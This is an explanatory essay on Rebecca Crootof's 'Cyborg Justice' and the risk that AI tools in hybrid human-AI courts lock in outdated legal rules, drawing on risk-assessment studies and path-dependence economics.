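# Rebecca Crootof's "Cyborg Justice" and the risk that AI in courts locks in the law

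## What does the essay say about putting AI in courts?

Technological-legal lock-in is the added resistance to change that legal rules and procedures acquire once someone builds them into software. The term comes from Rebecca Crootof's *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019), an essay about courts in which human judges work with artificial intelligence. Crootof, then an assistant professor at the University of Richmond School of Law, wrote about the United States and about common law, which judges develop case by case, guided by earlier decisions. When a new kind of dispute arises, common-law judges first compare it to old cases and later revise the rule. Even if no single decision matters much, many of them together can change the law substantially. Crootof fears that AI would slow this change.

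The essay grew out of remarks at the Columbia Law Review's 2019 symposium, "Common Law for the Age of AI", where Crootof replied to a manuscript by Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia. The Review published Wu's article in its November 2019 issue as *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?* In an interview with Andy Fitch, Wu said that there are too many disputes for human judges to decide them all in a reasoned way, and that the legal system already copes through shortcuts such as plea agreements and private arbitration. He expected courts to adopt software much as airliners adopted the autopilot, and he thought a fully automated court both far-fetched and undesirable. His prototype was content moderation at Facebook and Google, where software blocks some posts and complaints about others can reach a human through appeals. Crootof shares Wu's forecast and asks how such mixed systems would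 affect the law.

### Two kinds of hybrid court, and a mistaken example

"Cyborg justice" is Crootof's name for a hybrid human-AI judicial system. AI might advise a human judge as a career law clerk does, by researching the law and drafting opinions. Or AI might decide minor cases itself, with appeals going to a human. A court could also do both, with an AI-assisted judge hearing appeals from an AI's decisions. Crootof uses "AI" broadly to mean any program that can assist or replace a human decision-maker, including rule-following software and systems that learn from data.

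Her opening example, of a court where the machine decides first, was wrong. She relied on a March 2019 Wired report that an Estonian team was designing an AI to adjudicate claims of up to €7,000. The AI would start with contract disputes, read the documents the parties uploaded, and reach a decision they could appeal to a human judge. In February 2022, the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* and said that the country's public sector had never had such a project "or even an ambition". The ministry did plan to automate the order for payment, a simple procedure with few steps. About half of Estonia's civil cases went through the department that handles it.

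By March 2026 that procedure was semi-automated, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026). It covers monetary claims of up to €8,000. A creditor applies through the national e-File system, and algorithms prepare a payment order from the information the parties supply. Staff at Pärnu County Court still determine jurisdiction and make sure the documents reach the people concerned. The order can be enforced like a court judgment. The official description of the procedure does not expressly tell the parties that software produces the initial decision.

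The error only slightly weakens Crootof's argument. Her reasoning doesn't depend on Estonia, which is outside her stated subject anyway because it belongs to the civil-law tradition of written codes. She loses her one example of a court that lets a machine decide first, and with it some of the support for her remark that hybrid systems were "proliferating". The payment orders partly make up for this, since her broad definition of AI covers them, but filling in an order from the parties' own information is very different from ruling on a contested contract.

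### The case for and against an AI judge

Crootof starts with the failings of human judges. They disagree with one another, and the same judge may be less lenient when hungry, tired or bored. She cites research by Ozkan Eren and Naci Mocan, who found that juvenile court judges in Louisiana gave harsher sentences in the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost. Judges also take years to train, need time to decide cases, and eventually retire. Litigants sometimes wait so long that a ruling no longer helps them. Software looks better on these counts because it is cheap and fast, treats like inputs alike, and can run in as many copies as a court needs. Its advocates hope it would open the courts to people who now lack access.

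Crootof allowed that a program might calculate taxes or make a first assessment of whether someone had breached a contract. But she thought a generalist AI judge, able to apply rules in step with changing social mores, was infeasible "absent a breakthrough in machine intelligence" or a complete change in what people value about the common law. Her claim was about the systems of 2019, and she took her picture of AI from the legal scholar Harry Surden, who described programs that detect patterns in data, apply knowledge that people have encoded for them, and excel at narrow tasks such as chess. That description is a poor fit for general-purpose language models, which came into wide use a few years later. Her worry about lock-in still applies, because she held that it is at least as strong for courts with no human in them.

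Her doubt about context is less likely to become outdated than some of her others. Designers can build an understanding of circumstances into a system, but they do it before the case arises, perhaps in another place and for another culture, while a judge supplies it when deciding the case. Judges also absorb social norms by living among the people they judge, and they strengthen those norms, for better or worse, when they give reasons for a decision.

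The argument from public acceptance is weaker. Crootof cites a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Ezra Waldman, who found that people regard a legal decision as less legitimate the more an AI is involved in it. They also found that the source of the data mattered far more than the AI's involvement, and that either human oversight or notifying people removed the loss of legitimacy. The finding therefore counts against courts run by machines alone, but hardly against courts where humans and AI work together.

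Crootof describes three types of bias, using a scheme from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. Preexisting bias enters through training data and designers' choices. Technical bias comes from the system's limits, as when programmers simplify a messy situation to fit the code. Emergent bias appears later, as particular groups of users interact with the system. Courts are especially exposed to preexisting bias because good machine-readable legal data is scarce outside a few niches.

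A flaw in a widely used program recurs wherever courts use it, whereas one judge's mistake affects the parties to one case. An attacker who takes control of the program also gains more than anyone could by bribing or threatening a judge. The flaw may be hard to find, since some systems are opaque even to their designers and companies can cite trade secrets to refuse disclosure.

Eugene Volokh, a law professor whose *Chief Justice Robots* Crootof cites often, had answers to much of this. He pointed out that many prejudices of human judges are systemic too, so their errors are less contained than they look. He proposed a test under which people should accept software as a substitute for humans, including judges, if it performs at least as well as about ten average performers in the field. The test requires some way to compare performances, which is where the two sides disagree. Diagnoses can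 be compared for accuracy, but Wu told Fitch that law has no such measure, because litigated cases could usually go either way and because people care how a court reached its result as well as the result itself.

### The speed-limit experiment

Crootof's most concrete evidence is an experiment on enforcing speed limits, a law that ought to be easy to code. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented it at Stanford in April 2013. According to *Strict-ish liability?*, on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, they asked 52 programmers, each working alone, to write software that would compare a car's recorded speed with the limit and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reports that the speed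 data came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and that the researchers compiled the speed limits by hand. One group had to implement the letter of the law, another had to implement its intent, and a third worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed.

The drive lasted 66 minutes. The driver rarely exceeded the 55 mph limit and never by more than 10 mph, as Rebecca Beyer reported in *Can We Harness AI?* (2023). For the same scenarios, the programs that followed the letter of the law issued an average of 498.33 tickets (standard deviation 453.42), compared with 1.50 (standard deviation 5.68) for those that followed its intent.

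The large gap between the two averages is the weaker part of the evidence. The researchers had told one group to be literal and the other to follow the law's purpose, so their instructions produced some of the gap. Much of the rest must come from how the programmers counted offences. The car supplied a continuous stream of readings, and a programmer could treat each reading above the limit as an offence or a whole run of them as one. The speed limit doesn't specify which method to use, because a police officer with a radar gun never has to choose between them.

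The programs also varied widely within each group. The students who applied the law literally had the same data and the same instruction, yet the standard deviation of their ticket counts nearly equals the mean. Among the others it is almost four times the mean, which would fit a group where nearly every program issued no tickets and one or two issued a couple of dozen. Besides the counting, students had to decide whether to ignore small excesses, how far to favour the driver when allowing for sensor error, and whether to require a minimum time between tickets. When the researchers asked whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all but one said no, and according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), that student wanted a back door for herself.

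The experiment shows that turning even a numerical rule into software requires substantive legal decisions, which programmers will make if no one with authority does. That is enough for Crootof's argument, but it doesn't prove that a speed limit can't be coded. The students had no legal training, the data came from a single commute, and the experiment involved neither a judge nor a system that learns. The researchers themselves thought that a proper specification and rigorous testing would reduce the variation.

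More recent work on Italy's electoral law makes it harder to attribute the spread to inexperience. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) applied every admissible algorithmic reading of the statute as enacted to the complete data from the 2022 general election, and the outcomes differed because the text itself left room for different readings. People who favour writing law as code can take encouragement from such cases, since coding exposes ambiguities that lawmakers could then remove.

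In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, the speed-limit researchers Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argued that software designers have to settle every question of context in advance. They concluded that an agency that automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human discretion at another.

### What goes wrong when judge and machine work together

Crootof acknowledges the appeal of a hybrid court, in which judges work with AI. She cites a 2014 account in which teams of people and programs played better chess than either did alone. A judge relieved of routine work might also be more thoughtful and humane. Courts avoid some of the problems such teams face elsewhere, because a hearing can pause when the system fails and judges don't have to react at the speed of high-frequency trading.

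But pairing a judge with a machine is useful only if the judge actually evaluates the machine's recommendations. Overtrust means accepting a recommendation despite contrary evidence or a plainly unfair result, and a judge who does that is a figurehead, or a scapegoat when something goes wrong. Skills also fade, as when pilots became worse at interpreting unusual data and keeping track of their position after autopilots were introduced. Undertrust, or refusing to accept the machine's recommendations, can be healthy, but it can also leave a court paying for a system that nobody uses. A judge who follows surprising advice only some of the time may be less predictable than a judge with no machine. Poor interfaces make all these problems worse, and Crootof says they contributed to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

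Crootof's examples come from cockpits, control rooms and missile batteries. They show that trained professionals misjudge their machines, sometimes fatally, but not how often judges would. Still, the difficulty she draws from them is real. People learn how far to trust a tool by watching it fail, and an AI system that fails often enough to keep judges alert will be making errors in real litigants' cases.

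Incentives, like overtrust, can lead judges to follow an algorithm. If judges are criticised mainly for departing from its recommendation, they have a reason to follow it whatever they think of the case. Software makers respond to complaints too. Crootof cites the law professor Susan Morse's contrast between tax software, which is challenged when it complies too little with the law and so tends towards caution, and government benefit systems, which are challenged when they read the requirements too strictly and so tend towards leniency.

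The slowest of these changes is in what people expect of a court. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, whose 2019 article Crootof relies on heavily, contrast equitable justice, in which a judge uses discretion case by case and may show mercy, with codified justice, the standardised application of rules. AI is well suited to codified justice, which emphasises what can be measured. Crootof expects that the more courts use AI, the more the public will think of judging in those terms. The job may then appeal less to people who want to exercise judgment, which would change who becomes a judge.

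People may disagree about whether a shift toward codified justice would be a loss. Crootof concedes that discretion lets in bias, and a teenager whose sentence depended on a football result might well prefer codified justice. But the shift also weakens the safeguard that makes a hybrid court attractive, because a judge who sees the job as applying rules has little reason to override a machine that applies them.

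## How would AI tools lock in the law?

In the third part of the essay, Crootof explains how a court could go on applying outdated rules even though a human judge has the last word. Her argument has five steps:

1. Law needs both stability and change to be legitimate, and human judges supply much of the change.
2. Once a rule is in software, technical, economic and political obstacles make it hard to revise.
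3. Software steers people without their noticing, so few of them ask for a revision.
4. A model that learned from past cases stays as it is unless someone requires an update and pays for it.
5. The judge who works with the software may not make up for any of this.

### Where legal change comes from

Stability gives courts legitimacy because they treat like cases alike under long-tested rules. But a rule that suited one generation can produce results that the next finds unfair, so courts also need to change. Crootof, citing Re and Solow-Niederman, notes that human judges "update" without anyone planning it. Each judge has new experiences, and the bench changes as its members retire, die or change jobs.

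Human judges can be slow to change the law. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, notes that critics sometimes find human judging too conservative, since influential judges tend to preserve the values they grew up with decades earlier. Crootof's argument covers only the direction of AI's effect, because she doesn't estimate how fast courts would change with or without it.

Crootof acknowledges that people have praised code as a flexible way to regulate, but she argues that the institutions around the code can be rigid even if the code itself is easy to edit. Agencies have habits, organised interests lobby to keep what suits them, and early choices narrow later ones (path dependence). The result could be a "technological deep state" that resists a new administration's policies.

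At this point Crootof claims only that algorithms may become as hard to change as written law, which alone would make software no worse than a statute. But software can be harder to change than existing law, because someone must change the program as well as the rule, and because much of the common law is precedent rather than statute, and a single judge can begin to shift precedent.

Virginia's experience shows why that last point matters. In the early 2000s its courts began using risk assessments, which score how likely a convicted person is to reoffend, when sentencing some offenders. Stevenson and Doleac studied the results in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). In July 2002 the state's sentencing commission launched a statewide tool for nonviolent offenders. For those who scored below a cutoff, it recommended an alternative to jail or prison, or a shorter jail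 term. Two years later the cutoff rose by three points across the state. Human judges could hardly have changed course so uniformly. Whoever controls the software can therefore still change the law without difficulty, but individual judges, whom a common-law system relies on to start changes, lose the power to do so.

### Rules that people don't notice

Crootof thinks software is arguably harder to change than statutes or precedent because it is less visible. She relies on Lawrence Lessig's *Code v2* (2006), which describes four things that constrain what people do: law, social norms, the market and architecture. Lessig uses "architecture" to mean the way people have built the world, including its software. For example, a government could try to stop the theft of car radios by threatening thieves with life in prison, or manufacturers could program each radio to work in only one car. Both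 measures regulate theft, but the programming doesn't look like a law.

Lessig's example of the danger is racial segregation in American housing. Until 1948, property deeds could include covenants that banned sale to people of a particular race. By one estimate, such covenants had barred African Americans from buying 25% of the properties in south Chicago. After the Supreme Court struck the covenants down, local communities turned to architecture and zoning. They put highways without easy crossings between neighbourhoods and used railway tracks as dividing lines. The covenants' purpose had at least been explicit. Once the highways were built, people could describe continuing segregation as the residents' own choice, although governments had made any other choice difficult.

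Lessig objects to indirect regulation when a government hides what it is doing, because people can't hold it to account for a rule they don't recognise as a rule. He doesn't object to a speed bump, because drivers can tell that it is there to slow them down.

Crootof expects something similar in courts. If a program offers some options and leaves out others, judges may come to see the options it offers as the natural ways to decide a case, and perhaps the only ways. The design of an online court can also steer what litigants without lawyers do. When a rule is technical and hard to see, well-organised groups have an advantage over the general public in shaping it.

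The highways lasted partly because they were made of concrete. Software is like them only in obscuring the decisions behind it, so another of Lessig's examples is a closer comparison. In the late 1980s the federal government ordered doctors at family planning clinics it helped to fund not to discuss abortion as a method of family planning. A patient would probably take what her doctor told her as medical opinion, without realising that it reflected a political decision. Likewise, someone who hears a judge's ruling may not know that a threshold in a program shaped it.

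How easily people can see the threshold depends on the tool the court buys or builds. Lessig argues that governments should use open code, which outsiders can inspect, wherever the public needs to see how government acts. Virginia's tool was a points checklist on a worksheet, and a judge could find the exact score by turning the pages. A company's proprietary program may not allow this.

### Who updates the model?

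A system that finds patterns in past data can identify what used to matter, but it doesn't adapt by itself when circumstances change. Crootof gives the example of an Amazon program for reviewing job applications, which learned to mark women down because its training data reflected who had succeeded at the company before. She concludes that courts would need enforced requirements for frequent updates, some form of planned obsolescence, and a dedicated budget for both.

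Virginia offers some support. The state used its tool for nonviolent offenders for eleven years before revising it in 2013. Its permanent sentencing commission also built a tool for sex offenders from a sample of 579 people. That tool dated from July 2001 and was still in use when Stevenson and Doleac wrote in 2019. Neglect is an unlikely explanation, because the commission kept meticulous records.

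The delay may not have mattered much, though. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the 2013 revision, which removed socioeconomic markers from the nonviolent tool, changed incarceration, sentence lengths, racial disparities or reoffending. A tool may also stay in use for a long time because its owners still like it.

Volokh's more ambitious answer to the problem of updating is to replace AI judges every three years, about as often as people upgrade their computers. Each time, the latest programs would have to pass his test again, in which a human panel scores opinions by the programs and by human judges for persuasiveness without knowing who wrote them. New values would enter the law through the panel. He suggests that panel members could serve staggered eighteen-year terms to keep the courts from following every passing mood. He thinks AI judges chosen this way might follow changing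 attitudes better than human judges do.

The proposal would work only if several conditions were met. Someone must have the legal power to retire the old program, and Volokh expects that AI judges would require changes to the federal and state constitutions. Someone must pay for a new competition every three years and choose test cases that bring out the values in dispute. The panel must also have real alternatives, which it won't have if every new program learned from the same old decisions. Finally, the evaluators must know the law well, and Volokh concedes that reliance on AI judging could leave far fewer people who do.

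Volokh's proposal is also limited to programs that write full judicial opinions. The tools courts have used for years are simpler, and their outputs, such as risk scores and automated payment orders, come with no opinion for a panel to find persuasive.

### An invented example

Suppose a court uses a tool for disputes over consumer loans, and the tool treats annual interest above 30% as excessive. Most people agree with that figure when the court adopts the tool. Over the next decade, most people come to see anything above 20% as excessive, but nobody changes the tool.

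The court then receives 10,000 claims, and both thresholds give the same answer in 8,800 of them. In the other 1,200, the interest rate is between 20% and 30%, so the tool recommends enforcing loans that most people now consider unfair. If judges override 5% of those recommendations, 60 cases follow the new norm and 1,140 follow the old one.

Crootof explains that judges would override so few results because one aim of a hybrid court is to limit human discretion except in outlier cases. When society's norms shift, the unfair results are no longer outliers. A loan at 25% looks like hundreds of others on the list, so the judge sees no reason to stop and think about it. Overtrust in the tool and fading skills would make judges even less likely to override it.

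Crootof's example of a common unfair result is the federal law on cocaine, which set dramatically different sentences for possession depending on whether the drug was in solid or powder form. The example fits her argument poorly, because Congress wrote that law, human judges applied it, and it was already twenty years old when the report she cites appeared in 2006. Statutes can lock in unfairness without software. Her argument has more force for rules that judges made and could otherwise revise.

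Suppose someone retrains the tool on the court's recent decisions. In the 1,200 cases that matter, the court enforced the loan 95% of the time. A model that predicts the court's usual decision will therefore keep recommending enforcement and treat the 60 overrides as noise. If the overrides are spread evenly between 20% and 30%, judges would have to override more than 600 of the 1,200 recommendations before the threshold moved. This argument about retraining goes beyond Crootof's essay, which presents retraining on updated data as a way to reduce the problem. But here the updated data consist largely of decisions in which judges followed the tool's old recommendations. The court could break this feedback loop by withholding the recommendation in a random share of claims and retraining the tool on what judges decide in those.

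The result depends heavily on the override rate, and real rates vary widely. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who set bail with the help of an algorithm. According to a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one. Bail decisions are very different from loan disputes, but if the same rates applied to the 1,200 loan cases, 144 would follow the new norm at 12% and 648 at 54%. At the higher rate, retraining would bring the tool into line with society.

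### Do judges follow the tools?

The best evidence on how judges use AI tools comes from criminal courts. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on risk assessment tools and concluded that the tools had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They found that judges often overrode the tools and showed no sign of over-relying on them.

Their strongest evidence is a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, which *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes as the first in a real court to test how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. The tool used nine factors, covering age and criminal history, to recommend either cash bail or release without a deposit. The researchers showed the recommendation to the judge in a random selection of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024),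 in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. (The review mistakenly gives 70% as the figure for cases with the tool.) The increase of 5.6 percentage points amounts to about 53 of the 948 cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, and the judge's decisions became no more accurate.

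In Virginia, judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders whom the tool recommended for diversion from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac found no net effect on incarceration or sentence length for nonviolent offenders. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what we would expect if deference grew with habit.

The average was zero, however, because judges gave shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Defendants who scored just below Virginia's cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a larger influence on bail. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions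 by 30–40%. Albright suggests that the recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, and a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can cite that advice if the release goes wrong.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. This fits Crootof's prediction that scrutiny would push judges to follow the machine's recommendations.

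Some of the research also bears on whether judges can bring new values into the law by overriding a tool. Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But the researchers measured accuracy, and a judge may depart from an accurate prediction for a good reason. Virginia's judges were consistently lenient towards young defendants, whom the tool scored as high-risk, because courts have long regarded youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. If the judges had followed the tool completely, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by 4. So judges can override a tool as a matter of policy, and not only in unusual cases, which is more than Crootof expects. But Virginia's judges were applying an old norm, and none of these studies followed a court while society's norms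 changed.

Overall, the evidence weighs against lock-in by deference, in which the law stops changing because judges accept whatever the tool recommends. There is much less evidence about lock-in by procedure. Software also determines which cases get a recommendation, what information counts, where the cutoffs lie and which decisions need extra work, and all of this can stay the same even if judges regularly disagree with the tool.

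In Virginia, some of the gap in sentences at the cutoff may come from paperwork and career incentives rather than trust in the algorithm. When the tool recommended diversion, a wider range of sentences complied with the state's guidelines, so a judge could ignore the recommendation and still sentence within the normal range. But a judge who wanted to spare someone above the cutoff from jail or prison usually had to depart from the guidelines and give written reasons. From 2009, the legislature's reviews of judges seeking reappointment also included their compliance with the guidelines.

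The Dane County trial couldn't have detected an effect like this. It compared cases with and without a recommendation inside the same court, so it couldn't measure the effect of any procedure common to both groups. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail* describes a scale from courts with no algorithm, through predictions and then recommendations, to rules under which an algorithm dictates the outcome. The trials and the bail studies concern the middle of that scale. Procedural lock-in would be strongest near the far end, and Estonia's payment orders are much closer to that end.

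The review is limited because Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not search the literature systematically and most of the studies are American. Most of the tools are also simple statistical checklists, which give a busy judge far less to accept than a program that drafts a complete opinion does.

### Binding the future on purpose

Crootof grants that lock-in can be useful. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and she regards that as an exercise of his freedom. States do something similar when they accept constitutions and treaties that are hard to amend. A society might build a protection into its court software so that later officials couldn't quietly weaken it. Re and Solow-Niederman suggest protecting room for mercy in this way. Limits can also encourage invention, as the sonnet form does for poets and fixed technical standards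 do for programmers, and judges might find new ways to work within the software.

But Odysseus bound only himself, and he knew when the danger would end. Crootof asks who would choose what a court's software locks in. Often it would be a company seeking profit. An elected legislature has a better claim to decide, but even if programmers translated its wishes perfectly, it would bind later voters who had no say. Either way, the biases of the people choosing now would last into a society that may no longer share them.

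Crootof ends the essay with a one-sentence recommendation that designers of hybrid courts must ensure "opportunities for human judges to engage in the value balancing and norm incorporation" that keep the common law evolving. She doesn't say what counts as an opportunity, how often a court should review its software, or who could order a change. Her earlier call for regular updates and a budget for them is more specific, but she doesn't connect the updates to what judges have decided.

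In the invented loan court, judges could have applied the new norm in all 1,200 cases. They did so in 60, and the threshold stayed at 30%. When a common-law judge departs from an old rule and gives reasons, later judges can cite the decision and build on it. But overriding a program doesn't change it unless someone has the duty to read the judges' reasons and the power to change the code.

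## What is path dependence, and how much of the argument rests on it?

An outdated rule can also survive because of path dependence, in which early choices narrow later ones. Economists called the result "lock-in" decades before Crootof did, but she draws little on their theory. She names path dependence once in the text of her essay, to support her claim that algorithms may become as hard to change as written law. She bases her stronger claim, that algorithms may be even harder to change, on their low visibility.

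Path dependence appears once more, in a footnote, where it supports the essay's case for acting soon. Crootof writes that the structure of hybrid courts hasn't yet settled, which leaves "a bounded opportunity" to design them well. She cites Gaia Bernstein's *When New Technologies Are Still New* (2006), an article about privacy on the internet. Websites had begun collecting personal data in the mid-1990s, and a decade later American law still hadn't restricted the practice. By then the companies depended on one another to continue it, so none was likely to stop alone. Bernstein also drew on the idea of "closure", the point when people stop arguing about a technology's design, after which they rarely reopen the question.

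Bernstein thought the internet had settled quickly because its use spread rapidly after reaching a critical mass, because no central authority directed that spread, and because companies could monitor people without their noticing. She didn't argue that every technology settles this quickly. Court software may also hide its workings, but a state's judiciary often has the authority to order all its courts to change. Her article is a good reason to think about timing, but much weaker evidence that the opportunity to shape court software will soon pass.

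### Why the keyboard stayed the same

The economic theory took shape in the 1980s. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, Paul David (1985) called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent if events far in the past, including chance ones, can strongly influence its outcome. His example was the typewriter. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop its typebars jamming, and Remington began manufacturing it in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs soon avoided the jamming. But touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its inventors had adapted it to Remington's layout. Employers then had a reason to buy the keyboard typists knew, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, even though the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

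David attributed this to three conditions. Typists' skills had to match their keyboards. Each new user made the layout more attractive to the next, which economists call increasing returns. And typists couldn't easily unlearn what they knew, but manufacturers could by then switch layouts cheaply, so they built keyboards to suit the typists.

In a court, too, changing a threshold in a program may take one line of code, but clerks, lawyers and judges may have spent years fitting their work to the old one.

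### A model of courts buying software

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), W. Brian Arthur modelled two technologies competing for two kinds of adopter and showed how a small early lead can decide the outcome. Suppose the adopters are courts choosing between two programs, A and B, with half preferring each. They choose one at a time, in random order, and each keeps the program it chose.

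A court's own preference is worth 10 points. Every court that already uses a program adds 2 points to its value for the next court, because users uncover its faults and lawyers learn how it works. If *a* courts use A and *b* courts use B, the next court's payoffs are:

| | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Court that prefers A | 10 + 2*a* | 2*b* |
| Court that prefers B | 2*a* | 10 + 2*b* |

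A court that prefers A will still choose B when 2*b* is greater than 10 + 2*a*, that is, when B's lead, *b* − *a*, is greater than 5. In general, the lead must exceed the initial preference divided by the gain per adopter, here 10/2. The court is indifferent at a lead of five, but at six it chooses B, and so does every court after it, whichever option it initially preferred.

Until then, the lead rises or falls by one with each choice, as in a game of coin tosses. With these numbers, one program gets six ahead after 36 choices on average. A and B are equally likely to win, and the order in which the courts happen to choose decides which one does. If programs didn't improve with use, courts would buy what they preferred, and each program would end up with about half the market.

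The model also shows why acting early is easier. When A leads by six, a court that prefers B loses 2 points by choosing it, and a small subsidy would cover the loss. When A leads by 20, the loss is 30 points. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur accordingly concluded that standard taxes and subsidies can't easily change a locked-in outcome.

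Courts fit the model only partly. One program is certain to take over only if new adopters keep coming forever. With 50 choices, one for each American state, there is about a 22% chance that neither program ever gets six ahead. Arthur also assumed that nobody could set the technologies' prices and that adopters never reconsidered. But software companies can set prices to compete for contracts, and courts can reconsider when those contracts expire. He noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from wider use level off, as they might once a few dozen courts have tested a program.

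Arthur's model leaves out changes in people's values, which are what Crootof worries about. But Arthur thought that the most common real case differed from his model in this way. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and when conditions change, the users and their equipment have already adapted to it. One of his examples was the narrow gauge of British railways.

Suppose 40 courts buy program A while everyone prefers the rule it applies. Norms then shift, and every later court prefers the rule in program B by 10 points. But A's existing users make it worth 80 points more to the next court, so that court would choose B only if its preference for the new rule were more than eight times as strong. This locks in the law only if the rule can't be separated from the program. If A's maker puts the new rule into the next version, courts can keep the program and change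 the law.

### Would anyone correct the mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, objected that writers on path dependence were treating three different situations as one:

- **First degree:** an early choice lasts but does no harm, like a lifelong habit of parting one's hair on the left.
- **Second degree:** the choice turns out badly and is costly to change, but nobody could have known that when making it.
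- **Third degree:** people knew of a better option and could have had it, but still failed to take it.

Only the third is a mistake that someone could have avoided, and Liebowitz and Margolis thought such cases were rare. They examined an example of Arthur's in which technology A pays its first adopter 10 and improves slowly, while B pays 4 and improves quickly. Each adopter in turn chooses A, although a hundred adopters would receive 1,450 in total from A and 1,750 from B. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that an owner of B could afford to pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money from later ones. (They put B's total at 2,090, but Arthur's payoffs add up to 1,750.)

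They also pointed to home video. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder two years before RCA brought the rival VHS format to American shops in 1977. By mid-1979 VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States, largely because its tapes recorded for longer. They disputed David's keyboard story as well. David had cited US Navy experiments in favour of a layout patented by August Dvorak, who had supervised the experiments himself. David returned to the dispute in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999).

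Crootof's prediction requires only a mistake that nobody could have foreseen. A court adopts a rule that most people accept, public opinion changes, and the rule stays because replacing it is expensive. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the cost of changing institutions can keep a worse arrangement in place. They wouldn't call the result inefficient, but people would still lose cases under the old rule.

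Crootof's recommendation that courts set aside money for regular updates depends on two further claims, that the updates are worth their cost and that courts are likely to neglect them otherwise. Together, these claims imply an avoidable mistake, for which she offers little evidence. Such a mistake is still more plausible for courts than for video recorders, because Liebowitz and Margolis rely on someone being able to profit from correcting it. A borrower can't buy the court a fairer threshold, and a software company has little reason to develop one unless the court asks for it.

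### Precedent is path-dependent too

Courts were subject to path dependence long before they used software. Oona Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* (2001) identifies three ways precedent produces it. First, precedent has increasing returns, since each decision makes a similar one more likely. Second, the law evolves in bursts, and its history limits how far each burst can go. Third, the order in which courts consider competing alternatives affects which one they adopt. For example, a rule on high-interest loans might develop differently depending on whether the first borrower to sue was desperate or merely careless.

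Precedent may even make judges less likely to notice that society has changed. According to *The Path Dependence of the Law*, judges have less need to justify a decision when they see nothing new in the case. Crootof similarly fears that judges who use software will think carefully only about the outliers. She recognises that the common law is already conservative and calls software an "additional barrier". Her argument therefore depends on how much harder software makes it to change a rule than it already is.

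Judges can overrule a bad precedent. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, lists faulty reasoning, unworkable standards, abandoned doctrines and outdated factual assumptions as grounds on which the Supreme Court corrects its earlier decisions. This can take decades. The Court reaffirmed the core of *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 abortion ruling, in 1992 and overruled it only in 2022. Hathaway argues that courts should consider following precedent less strictly where path dependence is likely to be especially harmful.

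When a court overrules a precedent, someone still has to update any software that applies the old rule. Software may also make a rule harder to challenge. An appellant can attack the reasoning in an earlier opinion, but a programmer may have set a threshold without publishing any reasons.

Software is a much smaller obstacle to legislation than to legal changes that begin with individual judges. A legislature can change a rule and order the software updated in the same bill, and passing the bill is usually far harder than editing the program. Software may even help, since one update can reach every court at once.

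Some obstacles to changing a rule have nothing to do with software. If the law allows interest of up to 30%, lenders will write contracts that rely on that limit, whether a program or a precedent sets it. In *Path Dependence and Legal Development*, Bell argues that law sometimes breaks with its past, and that how far a rule can change depends on how many other parts of the law rely on it. Software can add to what relies on a rule, for example if a program also uses the 30% limit to determine which form a litigant receives and which cases go to a hearing.

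Replacing a court's program may not remove the legal rules built into it. The economic history entry *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gauge outlasts any piece of equipment built for it, because new trains must fit the old track and new track must fit the old trains. Likewise, a court that buys a new program might test it by checking that it gives the same answers as the old one. The planned obsolescence Crootof suggests would then replace the software but keep the old law, unless someone also had to review the rules.

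### What exactly gets locked in?

A court can be locked into a supplier's product, a legal rule or a view of what judging is for, and it can be locked into one without the others. It might depend completely on one company that updates the law in its product with every release, or it might change companies every few years and keep the same outdated rule each time.

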